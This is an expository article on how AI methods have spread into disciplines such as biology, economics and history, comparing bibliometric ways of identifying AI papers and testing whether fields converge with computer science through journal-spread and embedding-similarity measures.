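# The spread of AI research into other academic disciplines, and whether it makes them more like computer science

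## What it would mean for a field to become more like computer science

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that otherwise take human intelligence. For the past few decades computer scientists have done most of the work of developing it, but researchers in nearly every academic field now use AI, adapt it or write about it. In the *Nature* family of journals, the number of articles mentioning AI rose more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific discovery. (The publisher also launched new journals in those years, so AI's share of the articles rose less steeply than the count.)

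A biologist who trains a neural network borrows a method from computer science. She may also pick up a new vocabulary, a way of judging results, new collaborators, and an interest in certain problems. If enough biologists do this, biology could become more like computer science. Biologists could also adopt the method and otherwise work much as before, or the field could end up with a group of AI specialists whose work other biologists rarely read.

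### What makes a discipline

Degelsegger-Márquez (2021), writing on synthetic biology and building on the sociologists Anne Marcovich and Terry Shinn, defines a discipline as both a body of knowledge and an organisation. Its members share questions, methods and standards of evidence, and its organisation consists of journals, associations, degree programmes and jobs. In *The transverse science and technology culture*, Shinn and Joerges (2002) give the example of an American experimental physicist, who belongs to the physicists' professional body and publishes in *Physical Review Letters* or a similar journal.

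A typical paper in the AI branch of computer science proposes a method and shows that it beats earlier methods on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed score. Conference proceedings matter more than in most fields, and researchers rely on open online platforms to publish results quickly, as Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022) observe in *Artificial intelligence in science*. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, lists some of the vocabulary associated with machine learning: "benchmark", "training data", "representation" and "time complexity" (how a program's running time grows with the size of its input).

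Historians argue from documents, often at book length. An economist may spend most of a paper defending the claim that one thing caused another. Either field would become more like computer science if its members began to accept a benchmark score as a finding, to hire people for their programming, or to prefer questions that come with a large dataset. These changes can happen separately. For example, every economist could learn to program and still study the same questions, such as how a minimum wage affects employment.

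### What counts as AI research

*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024), a study of roughly 80 million publications, calls a paper AI-engaged if it develops AI, uses it or discusses it critically. This definition covers very different kinds of work. Biologists use AI to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) lists among the problems that AI has opened up. An economist estimating how a job-training scheme affects earnings can use machine learning to choose which of several hundred background characteristics to adjust for. A historian can run handwriting recognition on thousands of pages of court records and then search them. A philosopher can write about whether a language model understands anything without running one.

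The biologist, the economist and the historian have adopted AI as a research method, but the philosopher has not. Philosophers could publish more about AI every year without changing how they work. The usual way to find such papers is to search for AI terms, which doesn't distinguish papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) raises this objection, noting that a rising count may reflect more discussion, more adoption or more development.

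The term "AI" also covers different techniques in different decades. Early AI researchers mostly wrote explicit rules and logic for a machine to follow, an approach now known as symbolic AI, and the "expert systems" of the 1980s encoded specialists' knowledge in a similar way. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those examples. Deep learning does this with many layers of artificial neurons, and its use grew rapidly after an image-recognition contest in 2012. Generative models, the kind behind today's chatbots, are deep-learning systems that produce text, images or code. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) tracks 594 AI terms through about a million papers from 1970 to 2017. In those papers, logic programming had faded by about 1995, neural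 networks and data mining grew quickly soon afterwards, and deep learning then grew even faster.

Gargiulo and colleagues also measured how far AI papers lay from AI's three "native" fields, computer science, mathematics and statistics. They weighted each discipline's share of the AI papers by its squared distance to the nearest native field, where two disciplines are close if papers often cite them together. By this measure, AI research was spread widely across disciplines before 1988, including engineering, philosophy and psychology. It then concentrated in the native fields until 2010 and has spread out again since. Some disciplines are therefore returning to AI research, such as psychology, where researchers in 1975 worked on AI without importing anything from computer science.

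### Three accounts and their predictions

Duede and colleagues present two of the possibilities as rival predictions. On the convergence account, researchers in a field approach problems as AI researchers in computer science do, and their papers should come to resemble computer science papers on AI. On the retention account, they take up AI in their own discipline's way, and their AI papers should remain similar to the field's other papers. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate community, in which AI specialists form their own group within the field. The following predictions extend each account beyond the content of papers.

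| Account | Content of papers | Citations | People | Choice of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | AI papers move toward computer science, and the rest of the field follows | The field as a whole cites more computer science | Computing skills become a normal condition of training and hiring | Problems with large datasets and a measurable score displace others |
| Retention | AI papers stay close to the field's other papers | AI papers cite mainly the field's own literature, plus a few sources for the tool | Existing members learn the methods, and training otherwise stays the same | The field's old questions, with a new tool |
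| Separate community | AI papers move away from the field's other papers, which stay put | AI papers cite one another and computer science; the rest of the field seldom cites them | A distinct group with its own journals and co-authors | Two agendas side by side |

A field's AI papers move toward computer science whether the whole field is converging with it or the AI papers are separating from the rest of the field. The field's other papers distinguish the two cases, because they also move toward computer science only if the field is converging. It therefore matters that Duede and colleagues also tracked papers that do not engage with AI. They compare the result to oil and water.

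The accounts can also be true at different times or in different parts of one field. And a field might gradually become more like computer science for reasons that have little to do with AI. For example, cheap DNA sequencing gave biologists enormous datasets and a need for programmers well before deep learning.

### Instruments built for many users

Shinn and Joerges have a theory of how a tool can serve many disciplines while the disciplines stay separate. They call such tools research-technologies, and their main case is the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins samples at very high speed. Jesse Beams, later head of physics at the University of Virginia, first needed a fast rotor to time very short events for his 1924 dissertation. He drove the early versions with air turbines, then added a flexible shaft, then put the rotor in a vacuum to eliminate air friction, and finally suspended and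 spun it with magnets. Biomedical researchers used the machines on bacteria and viruses, the Manhattan Project tested them for separating isotopes, and physicists measured the pressure of light with a version that turned more than three million times a second.

Beams designed his machine for general use. Users could take it apart, keep what they needed and rebuild it for their own laboratory, which Shinn and Joerges call dis-embedding and re-embedding. He also served at least eleven organizations besides his university. The machine gave specialists in medicine, aviation and physics a common language of measurement, revolutions per second, but virology did not turn into physics as a result. In *Regimes of science production and diffusion*, Marcovich and Shinn argue more generally that differentiation and interaction in science go together. Applied to AI, their theory suggests that fields are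 more likely to remain distinct while sharing some vocabulary.

AI fits this model awkwardly in one respect, though, because it has a home discipline, with degrees, conferences and a job market. Research-technologists had no discipline of their own and were wary of acquiring one. When German instrument-makers ran a training school between 1879 and 1891, critics objected that certifying its graduates would isolate them from the fields they were meant to serve. The school was also short of students and money. AI's home discipline gives other fields a way to converge that the ultracentrifuge did not. A biology department that wants AI skills can hire people trained by computer scientists, and they bring computer scientists' habits with them.

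Hentschel (2015), in *A periodization of research technologies and of the emergency of genericity*, added a time dimension with four stages: prehistory, exploration, optimization and diffusion. In the early stages, as Fontaine and colleagues explain, the people who design and test an instrument work as a closed group for a while, and often form a small interdisciplinary field that studies the instrument itself. Later they adapt it to other settings and the boundaries loosen, as happened with lasers and X-rays. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that the whole cycle may repeat inside each discipline that receives the instrument. If so, we should expect AI specialists to form a closed group early on, and the separate-community account describes a phase. The weakness of this idea is that the stages have no dates, so an observer partway through cannot tell whether a closed group will later open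 up or remain separate.

### AI as a method of invention

Economists approached the subject using an idea from the study of hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridization gave breeders a way to produce many better varieties rather than just one, and in 1957 Zvi Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing". Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, combined this idea with that of a general purpose technology, which has uses across many sectors, prompts further innovation in each, and keeps improving quickly. The electric motor is a standard example. A method of invention need not be general. Genetically engineered research mice, for example, changed how biomedical scientists work but are of no use in aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues argued that deep learning looks like both a method of invention and a general purpose technology.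 Bianchini and colleagues applied the argument to science, using the term "general method of invention", and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, apply both concepts to generative AI.

This theory is most relevant to how researchers choose problems. Cockburn and colleagues compare machine learning to the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles but, in microscopes and telescopes, made it possible to study subjects that nobody could have studied before. By their reasoning, AI should not only make existing research cheaper but also change which questions researchers consider feasible.

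It is less clear whether that makes fields more alike, and the theory can support either answer. If researchers everywhere gather a large dataset, train a model and predict, they share an approach, which favours convergence. But a general purpose technology needs further invention wherever people apply it. Corn breeders, for example, used one method but still had to produce different varieties for different localities.

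### The precedent of statistics

Something like this has happened before. Between 1919 and 1933 Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where researchers needed a way to interpret new experimental results. Farming had long raised such questions; *The Empire of Chance* (1989) mentions which fertilizer is better and which strain of potato yields most. In Fisher's procedure, one starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the fertilizer makes no difference, and calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. This probability is called the p-value. Fisher came to insist that no fixed threshold for the p-value could replace judgement.

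Other disciplines changed what they took from Fisher. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) argues that textbook writers in psychology and other social sciences mixed Fisher's procedure with the incompatible theory of his rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and dropped the judgement that both sides had demanded. The resulting ritual of always testing a hypothesis of no effect with a 5% cut-off became standard in psychology in the 1950s and then spread to economics, sociology, ecology and medicine. Statisticians did not practise it. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026) explains the spread by the rapid growth of American universities after the war. Departments were full of people with uneven training, and the ritual met their need for a procedure that anyone could carry out without first settling questions of context.

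So these fields grew more like one another without growing much more like statistics, which none of the three accounts quite describes. A study of AI's spread that compares each field only with computer science could miss a similar convergence. Statistical tools also changed ideas as well as procedures. *Discovery in Cognitive Psychology* (Gigerenzer, 2008) traces how statistical inference entered American psychology as a technique in the 1940s and 1950s and in the 1960s and 1970s became a theory of how the mind works.

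The ultracentrifuge and the significance test also suggest two ways for a tool to spread. Users could take Beams's machine apart to see how it worked, while users of the significance test, on Ting's account, never had to understand its workings. AI spreads in both ways. A laboratory that retrains a network on its own microscope images has to learn a good deal of machine learning, but a historian who uploads scans to a transcription service doesn't have to learn any. The comparison is limited because the significance test kept one form for decades, whereas AI tools change every year.

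### What publication records can show

Most evidence on these questions comes from bibliometrics, the measurement of research through its publication records. A publication database holds a record for each paper, typically with the title, authors, journal, date and references, and sometimes the abstract. The database that Duede and colleagues used, the Semantic Scholar Academic Graph, had abstracts for only 101 million of its roughly 214 million records. They kept only English abstracts, and left out law, sociology and geography because coverage varied too much from year to year. Field labels also differ between databases. Fontaine and colleagues counted 281 journals labelled as neuroscience in one major database, Web of Science, in 2021, and 608 in another, SCImago. SCImago lists the journal *Neurocomputing* under both neuroscience and computer science, while Web of Science lists it only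 under computer science.

Researchers compare papers' content using embeddings. A language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, or vector, so that papers with similar content get similar vectors. In the system that Fontaine used, each vector has 768 numbers. The average of a group's vectors is its centroid. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, (1, 0) scores 1 with (2, 0), about 0.71 with (1, 1), and 0 with (0, 1).

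The average position of a field's AI papers can mislead. If half of them read like computer science and half like philosophy, the average falls between the two, where there may be no papers. Abstracts also show a paper's vocabulary more readily than its standards of evidence, so a biology paper that mentions a neural network in its abstract may land nearer to computer science while asking an ordinary biological question. The embeddings in *Oil & Water?* come from a model trained to place papers close together when one cites the other, so agreement between an embedding study and a citation study is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two methods were independent.

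Citations show that an author acknowledged a piece of work, but not why. Researchers may cite a famous deep-learning paper because they engaged closely with it, or just to credit software as a courtesy. They can also use a method routinely without citing its source, as few people who report a p-value cite Fisher. Hiring decisions, course syllabuses, referees' objections and abandoned projects appear in citation databases indirectly or not at all.

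The same publication data can fit either retention or convergence. Bianchini and colleagues found that around 1990, about 70% of life-science papers on neural networks appeared in journals that Web of Science also classed as computer science. By 2018 the share was about 20%. They interpret the fall as a sign that life scientists had made the technology their own, which would support retention. But Web of Science classifies journals rather than individual papers, so the share would also fall if biology journals had started to print papers that read like computer science, which would be convergence.

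## How AI papers are identified, and how many each field publishes

The number of AI papers counted depends heavily on the rule for deciding which papers qualify. Duede and colleagues counted nearly 9% of all papers from 2022 as AI-engaged. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that 0.75% of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 used AI. The two teams used different procedures and also covered different fields and years, and it takes some work to see how much each difference matters.

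### Searching for AI terms

The simplest way to identify AI papers is to search abstracts for AI terms, but choosing the terms is hard. Duede and colleagues began with a few obvious ones, such as "machine learning" and "deep neural network". They then ran a program called word2vec on papers from four AI-related categories of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. For each starting term, the team added the ten terms with the highest cosine similarity to it. AI researchers at the University of Chicago, Harvard and Argonne National Laboratory removed terms that would catch unrelated papers and added missing ones. The team repeated this cycle twice. They counted a paper as AI-engaged if its abstract contained at least one term from the final list.

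The final list leaves out "convolutional", which mathematicians use in ways unrelated to neural networks, and "ML", which can mean millilitres. But the experts judged terms rather than papers, so the procedure gives no error rate. The list is also designed to find present-day AI. Researchers who built rule-based systems in the 1980s used different words, so the search probably misses some of what people called AI in 1985. That would make the later growth look steeper than it was.

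The terms used to identify AI papers in fields such as economics or biology can also come from computer science. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* describes how Gao and Wang took the most frequent technical phrases from papers in five AI subfields, such as computer vision, and searched for them in nearly 75 million papers from 1960 to 2019.

### Training a classifier on AI journals

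Hao and colleagues looked only for papers that use AI for research, and they did so without a word list. Their study first appeared in 2024, and the version that *Nature* accepted extends to 2025. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which means they trained it further on examples of a particular task. The task was to estimate, from a title or an abstract, the probability that a paper involves AI.

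Fine-tuning takes thousands of labelled examples, so the team labelled papers by where they were published rather than by hand. Within six disciplines (biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology), they found 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences and treated these as AI papers. They used a random 1% of the remaining papers as non-AI examples. They then used the trained model to estimate the probability that each paper in OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, was an AI paper. They added journals and conferences to the list of AI venues if they had more than 100 papers and an average AI probability above 80%, or if their names included "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The team trained the model again on examples from this longer list. The final classifier averages the outputs of two models, one for titles and one for abstracts.

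To test the model, twelve people with experience of AI research labelled 1,320 papers without seeing its results. Three people labelled each paper, and they agreed almost perfectly. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.964, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Measured against the majority label, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of papers marked as AI that are correctly marked, and recall, the share of AI papers that the model identifies, so a low value for either pulls the score down.

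The model wrongly classed one geoscience paper as AI because of the words "representing" and "deep", although "deep" described a degree of uncertainty. A more serious worry is that the training data favour papers that present themselves as AI research. The positive examples came from AI venues, and the counterexamples will have included some papers that do use AI. The classifier may well miss a biology paper that uses a standard algorithm in one step of a longer analysis, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss subtle and unmentioned uses.

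### Asking a language model about methods

For *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres and colleagues used a small version of Qwen-2.5, a general-purpose language model, to identify AI papers among about 228 million works in OpenAlex. They first instructed the model to copy the sentences about methods word for word from each abstract. They then gave it only those sentences and had it list the methods and label whether any were related to AI. Using two steps keeps passing mentions of AI out of the count. If an abstract mentions AI's growing role in hospitals and then reports interviews with nurses, only the interviews should reach the second step.

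Five coders checked the model's results on 911 abstracts, with three coders per abstract. The model identified abstracts that reported AI methods with a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2% against the labels the coders agreed among themselves. The scores rise to 85.8% and 97.9% against labels the coders settled after comparing their own with the model's, but those labels are a less independent test. Depending on which labels are used, roughly one in six or one in seven of the works that the model marks as using AI does not use it.

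The paper also reports a false negative rate of 6.7% and a false positive rate of 0.88%, and infers that it is unlikely to overstate adoption. These two numbers appear to be swapped, because a classifier with higher recall than precision must produce more false positives than false negatives.

The coders agreed on the AI question in only 75.4% of cases, far less often than the experts who labelled papers for Hao and colleagues. The coders came from engineering, the social sciences and the life sciences, and were told to make their best guess. The hard cases included elastic net regularization, a form of regression, and Artificial Bee Colony, a search procedure modelled on foraging bees. AI specialists may share an understanding of what AI covers that people in other disciplines lack.

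### Sorting papers by the part AI plays

In *Tracking AI's Scientific Anatomy*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2025) use GPT-4 and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, to sort papers into four modes. Foundational papers develop AI itself, for example a new way to train a network. Adaptation papers modify AI for a field's own problem, as when chemists redesign a network so that rotating a molecule does not change the network's predictions. Tool papers apply AI without modifying it, as when a hospital team runs ordinary image-recognition software on X-rays. Discussion papers examine AI without using it.

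If AI papers make up 5% of the papers in each of two fields, but most of them adapt AI methods in one field and discuss AI in the other, researchers in the first field have moved much closer to computer science in their daily work.

A word search counts papers from all four modes together. The procedures in Hao and colleagues and *When AI Meets Science* are meant mainly to find adaptation and tool papers, but the modes overlap. Engineers often develop a method and apply it in the same paper, and a paper of any kind may also discuss AI.

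### Why the totals differ

| Study | Fields and years | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | 20 fields, 2022 | An AI term in the abstract | Nearly 9% of papers |
| Hao and colleagues | Six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | AI used in the research, judged from title and abstract | 0.75% of papers |
| *When AI Meets Science* | Four domains, 2024 | An AI method in the abstract | 2.8% to 10.7% of works that report a method |

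The two totals at the start of this section differ by a factor of twelve, partly because of the years they cover. If the share of AI papers had risen at a constant rate from 0.6% in 1985 to 9% in 2022, while the total number of papers grew by 5% a year, the share for the whole period would be between 4% and 5%, about half the 2022 figure. The years can't explain the whole difference, though. Hao and colleagues' dataset has about 4.8 million papers from 2023 onward. Even if all 310,957 of their AI papers were from those years, the share would be only 6.5%, and many of them are older.

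The choice of fields also contributes to the difference. Duede and colleagues included computer science and engineering, while Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where most new AI methods appear. Most of the papers Hao and colleagues studied are in medicine and biology, where adoption is perhaps a quarter below the average for all domains, based on figures in *When AI Meets Science*. On these rough numbers, years and fields together explain roughly a threefold difference. The remaining factor of about four comes from how the teams identified AI papers, because one counted every mention of AI and the other counted only recognizable use.

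*Identifying AI Research*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared four methods on the same papers: keyword search, an existing field-of-study classification, clusters of related research, and a model trained on expert labels from arXiv. The choice of method changed which papers counted as AI. The trained model did much better than the others on English text, but CSET recommended keyword search for Chinese-language text.

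Researchers also disagree about which techniques count as AI. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many correlated measurements into a few, is older than electronic computers. Hao and colleagues list it among the most common AI methods in the natural sciences, but *When AI Meets Science* lists it as a non-AI statistical method.

### What abstracts leave out

All of these procedures rely on titles or abstracts, which don't have room to mention every method. To see how much this matters, Castro-Torres and colleagues ran their model on both the abstracts and the methods sections of 347,522 articles in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers all the sciences. The model found AI methods in 2.1% of the articles when it used the abstracts and in 7.6% when it used the methods sections.

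The gap varied by field. The share rose from 2.4% to 11.2% in the social sciences and humanities and from 1.6% to 7.1% in the life sciences, more than quadrupling in both. In the medical sciences it tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. Comparisons between fields based on abstracts may therefore understate how much social scientists and biologists have taken up AI relative to medical researchers.

Abstracts also exaggerate growth. The abstract-based share roughly quadrupled, from 1.1% for the years up to 2019 to 4.6% for 2020–2024, while the full-text share slightly more than doubled, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Authors seem to have become more likely to mention AI in their abstracts, although Castro-Torres and colleagues had expected the opposite as AI became routine. The full-text figures also have problems, because *PLOS ONE* favours empirical and quantitative work, so its articles are not typical, and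 because nobody checked how often the model wrongly found AI in the longer texts.

### Levels and growth by field

*When AI Meets Science* has the most detailed figures for AI adoption. They are shares of the works that report a method, and about half of all works did so in 2024. As shares of all published works, the figures would be roughly half as large.

| Domain | Adoption in 2024 | Leading fields | Trailing fields |
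|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science (23.5%), then control and systems engineering | Chemistry, materials science |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience (10%), then molecular biology and plant science (both above 5%) | Agricultural and biological sciences; ecology and evolution (including values below 1%) |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology (5.4%) | Most other fields lie between 3% and 4% |
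| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business, management and accounting (5.7%) | Education; arts and humanities (both below 1%) |

AI use varies widely between fields in the same domain. Neuroscientists use AI about as often as the average for physical sciences and engineering, while ecologists rarely report using it. Chemistry and materials science rank lowest in their domain for AI use, but still rank above most fields in the other three domains.

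Adoption is measured only among works that report a method, which matters particularly in the humanities. A philosophy paper that argues from concepts has no method of the kind the model detects, so it is left out of the calculation. Even among the remaining works, adoption in the arts and humanities is below 1%, up twelvefold from less than 0.1% in 2005. A few specialties may use AI actively, but AI methods can hardly have changed how most humanities scholars worked by 2024.

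From 2005, AI research grew at least fourfold in every field except control and systems engineering, where it grew not quite threefold. Engineers in that field had adopted AI early and already used it more than anyone else outside computer science. The largest proportional increases were in fields that started late, such as dentistry (23-fold) and medicine (20-fold). Before about 2016, a few leading fields in each domain accounted for much of the rise. After that, growth became exponential nearly everywhere, with mathematics the clearest exception and energy research a partial one.

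Studies using other procedures also find rapid growth, though their figures are hard to compare because they start from different years and very low levels. Duede and colleagues report that engagement with AI rose 1,293% from 1985 to 2022. Hao and colleagues report that AI's share of papers rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025.

The newest broad count comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI. *AI Index Report 2026* found about 80,150 AI-related natural-science papers from 2025 in the Web of Science database, 26% more than the 63,547 from 2024. The 2025 papers made up 6.8% of all natural-science papers. The share was 8.8% in Earth science, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences, all up from below 1% in 2010. Stanford HAI treats these as papers that mention AI, so the count is closer to a measure of engagement than of adoption.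 The physical sciences come last here but lead the table above, mostly because Stanford HAI's category covers mathematics, physics and chemistry but not computer science or engineering.

These counts aren't designed to capture researchers who use a chatbot to draft or polish their prose. *Quo Vadis?* cites estimates from September 2024 that as much as 22% of published work in computer science, and up to about 9% in mathematics, showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If those estimates are roughly right, far more mathematicians were writing with AI than the slow growth of AI methods in their field would suggest.

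### Fields that discuss AI more than they use it

If a field's engagement with AI is well above its adoption, some of its AI papers don't use AI as a research method. *When AI Meets Science* estimates this gap by comparing its language-model results with a search for 60 AI terms. The search gives a higher share than the model throughout in two domains. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that many authors in the physical sciences and engineering name AI methods because they are developing them, while more authors in the social sciences and humanities are commenting on AI or criticizing it.

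The life and health sciences have no comparable tradition of developing or debating AI methods. The two lines stayed close together until 2002 in the life sciences and 2014 in medicine. The engagement line has been higher since, which may mean that biologists and doctors started using AI before they began to discuss it. In the social sciences and humanities, researchers have discussed AI for as long as they have used it.

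The gap is only a rough measure, because it reflects differences in how the two activities were measured as well as differences between the activities themselves. The 60 terms include "training model", which in an education paper could easily refer to a way of training teachers. They also include many names of techniques but not the phrase "artificial intelligence". An essay on whether artificial intelligence could have moral standing might contain none of the terms, so the search probably undercounts discussion of AI where such discussion is most common.

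A study of generative AI by Ding, Lawson and Shapira independently supports this. According to *Quo Vadis?*, the study found that publications on generative AI have grown especially fast since 2022 in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where researchers now study AI's effects on society. Education and the arts and humanities also have the lowest AI adoption in their domain, so scholars there are evidently writing a lot about AI without using it in their methods.

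### Which kinds of AI each field takes up

Two fields with the same share of AI papers may also use different techniques. Gargiulo and colleagues mapped these differences with the glossary of 594 terms described earlier. They linked two terms whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract, kept the statistically significant links, and used an algorithm to find groups of terms with more links to one another than to the rest. It found fifteen specialities, including expert systems, robotics, computer vision, speech recognition, genetic algorithms and deep learning.

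About 48% of the AI papers in their collection, which ends in 2017, came from outside computer science, mathematics and statistics. To see which disciplines had more than their share, they calculated how many AI papers each would have if AI papers were spread across disciplines in proportion to their total output. A discipline's score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the sum of the two. A discipline with three times as many AI papers as expected scores 0.5, and one with a third as many scores −0.5.

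Engineering, robotics, imaging and technical branches of medicine such as neuroimaging scored high. Physics scored lower than management, geography and linguistics, so a discipline's use of mathematics is a poor predictor of its interest in AI. The arts and humanities were the only group with consistently low scores. In every group, the journals with the most AI papers tended to specialize in computational methods, as one would expect if AI specialists were forming their own community.

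AI specialities spread unevenly across fields. Physical and life scientists mostly took up general machine learning, classifiers and dimensionality reduction (which includes principal component analysis). Social scientists also used machine learning and dimensionality reduction, along with expert systems and natural language processing (the analysis of text by computer). Optimization, the speciality with the most papers, appeared mostly in technology and, to a lesser extent, the physical sciences. In the arts and humanities, most applications involved expert systems.

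These preferences affected how each discipline's rank changed over time. Several social sciences ranked high for AI in the 1990s because they worked with symbolic AI and expert systems, and they fell sharply as those approaches declined. Neuroimaging, a much younger field, climbed quickly.

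## Whether a field's AI papers read more like computer science

Two fields can publish the same share of AI papers, using the same techniques, and still write them very differently. A paper that uses a neural network to find tumours may read like the rest of oncology, with biopsies and survival rates, or like a computer vision conference paper. Duede and colleagues looked for this difference in papers from 20 fields, going back to 1985. They measured how widely each field's AI papers had spread across its journals, and whether those papers had become more like AI papers in computer science. Their summary, that AI work and the rest of a field behave like oil and water, fits some fields much better than others, and it relies on a regression that is weaker than it looks.

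### Spread across journals

A field could publish thousands of AI papers in a few specialist journals that most of its members never open. To measure this, Duede and colleagues took the percentage of AI-engaged papers in each of a field's journals and conferences and calculated the Gini coefficient of those percentages. Economists mostly use the Gini coefficient for incomes, where 0 means that everyone earns the same and a value near 1 means that one person earns almost everything. With n journals sorted from the lowest AI percentage to the highest, and x_i standing for the percentage in journal number i, the formula is

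$$G = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n}{n\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)}, \quad \text{with weights } w_i = 2i - n - 1$$

Ubiquity is 1 − G, so a higher score means a more even spread.

In a field with five journals, the weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. If AI papers make up 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10% of the journals' papers, the numerator is 2 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 60 and the denominator is 5 × 20 = 100. G is 0.6, so ubiquity is 0.4. If the percentages are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5, they still add up to 20, but the numerator falls to 14 and ubiquity rises to 0.86. Doubling every percentage doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so ubiquity stays the same.

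Ubiquity rose in every field, especially fast in the last decade of the data, but it averaged only 0.15 across all fields and years. A field would get that score if 15% of its journals published AI papers at the same rate and the other 85% published none.

Doubling every percentage leaves the ubiquity score unchanged, but growth in the number of AI papers can still affect it because papers come in whole numbers. A field with 1,000 journals and 200 AI papers must have at least 800 journals without any, so its ubiquity can't exceed 0.2. The same problem arises in criminology. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) points out that the Gini coefficient is biased when a city has fewer crimes than places where a crime could happen. It proposes a version that compares the observed pattern with the most even pattern possible for that number of crimes. Duede and colleagues used the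 ordinary Gini coefficient.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose every journal prints 100 papers a year and AI papers land in journals purely by chance. If 0.6% of papers are AI papers, about the 1985 level, ubiquity is roughly 0.37. At 9%, about the 2022 level, it is roughly 0.81. If journals print only 20 papers a year, the same increase raises ubiquity from 0.11 to 0.60. In both cases, ubiquity rises only because there are more AI papers, with no change in how editors or authors behave.

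The measured rise means that readers of more journals now come across AI papers. It doesn't show that AI papers became less clustered than growth in their numbers alone would make them. Testing that would require comparing each year's score with the score expected by chance for that year. The rise is mild evidence against one version of the separate-community account, in which AI specialists keep to their own journals, but specialists can publish across a field's journals and still write mainly for one another.

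### Three similarities for every field and year

To find out what the papers were like, Duede and colleagues used embeddings from a model called SPECTER2. For each field and year they calculated two centroids, one for the AI-engaged papers and one for all the others. They compared both with the centroid of that year's AI papers in computer science, and then with each other. The average cosine similarity was

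- 0.71 between a field's AI papers and computer science's AI papers,
- 0.56 between a field's other papers and computer science's AI papers,
- 0.94 between a field's AI papers and its other papers.

Expressed as angles between the average vectors, these are about 45, 56 and 20 degrees.

The gap between 0.71 and 0.56 is almost guaranteed. Duede and colleagues selected the AI papers because their abstracts contained AI terms, and abstracts that share these terms will resemble each other. They acknowledge that the gap is unsurprising.

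The 0.94 seems at first to strongly support the retention account. On average, biologists who write about AI still write like biologists. Duede and colleagues suggest this is because journals only accept papers that readers can recognize as contributions to the field.

But a cosine similarity of 0.94 is weaker evidence of resemblance than it seems. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual papers, so two centroids nearly always lie closer together than two typical papers. Embeddings also tend to share a direction, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how such dominant directions can make unrelated items look close. If, for illustration, half of the squared length of every centroid came from a component common to all scientific abstracts, removing it would change 0.94 to 0.88, 0.71 to 0.42 and 0.56 to 0.12. The order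 would stay the same, but the gaps between the values would double. Percentage changes are even more sensitive. A rise from 0.56 to 0.62 is an increase of 11%, but with the common component removed it becomes a rise from 0.12 to 0.24, or 100%.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of zero point matters in practice. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten embedding models, including SPECTER2, on 500,000 papers from 26 disciplines. For 81% of the pairs of disciplines, at least two models consistently gave opposite results for which discipline's papers were more widely spread, as measured by angles. Subtracting the average vector from every paper's vector before measuring the angles cut this to 46%.

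### Fields moved in different directions

The changes over time are better evidence about the three accounts than the averages are. The table gives the percentage change in each similarity from 1985 to 2023 for nine of the 20 fields.

| Field | AI papers and computer science's AI papers | Other papers and computer science's AI papers | The field's AI papers and its other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
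| Environmental science | +42.7 | +9.6 | −12.7 |
| Medicine | +37.4 | +25.3 | −6.2 |
| Biology | +27.8 | +15.3 | −2.0 |
| Economics | +19.1 | +1.1 | −3.9 |
| History | +12.2 | −9.3 | −7.4 |
| Political science | +7.5 | −15.8 | −3.2 |
| Linguistics | −9.2 | −9.2 | +1.7 |
| Education | −12.0 | −17.7 | −1.6 |
| Philosophy | −18.5 | −9.9 | +3.1 |

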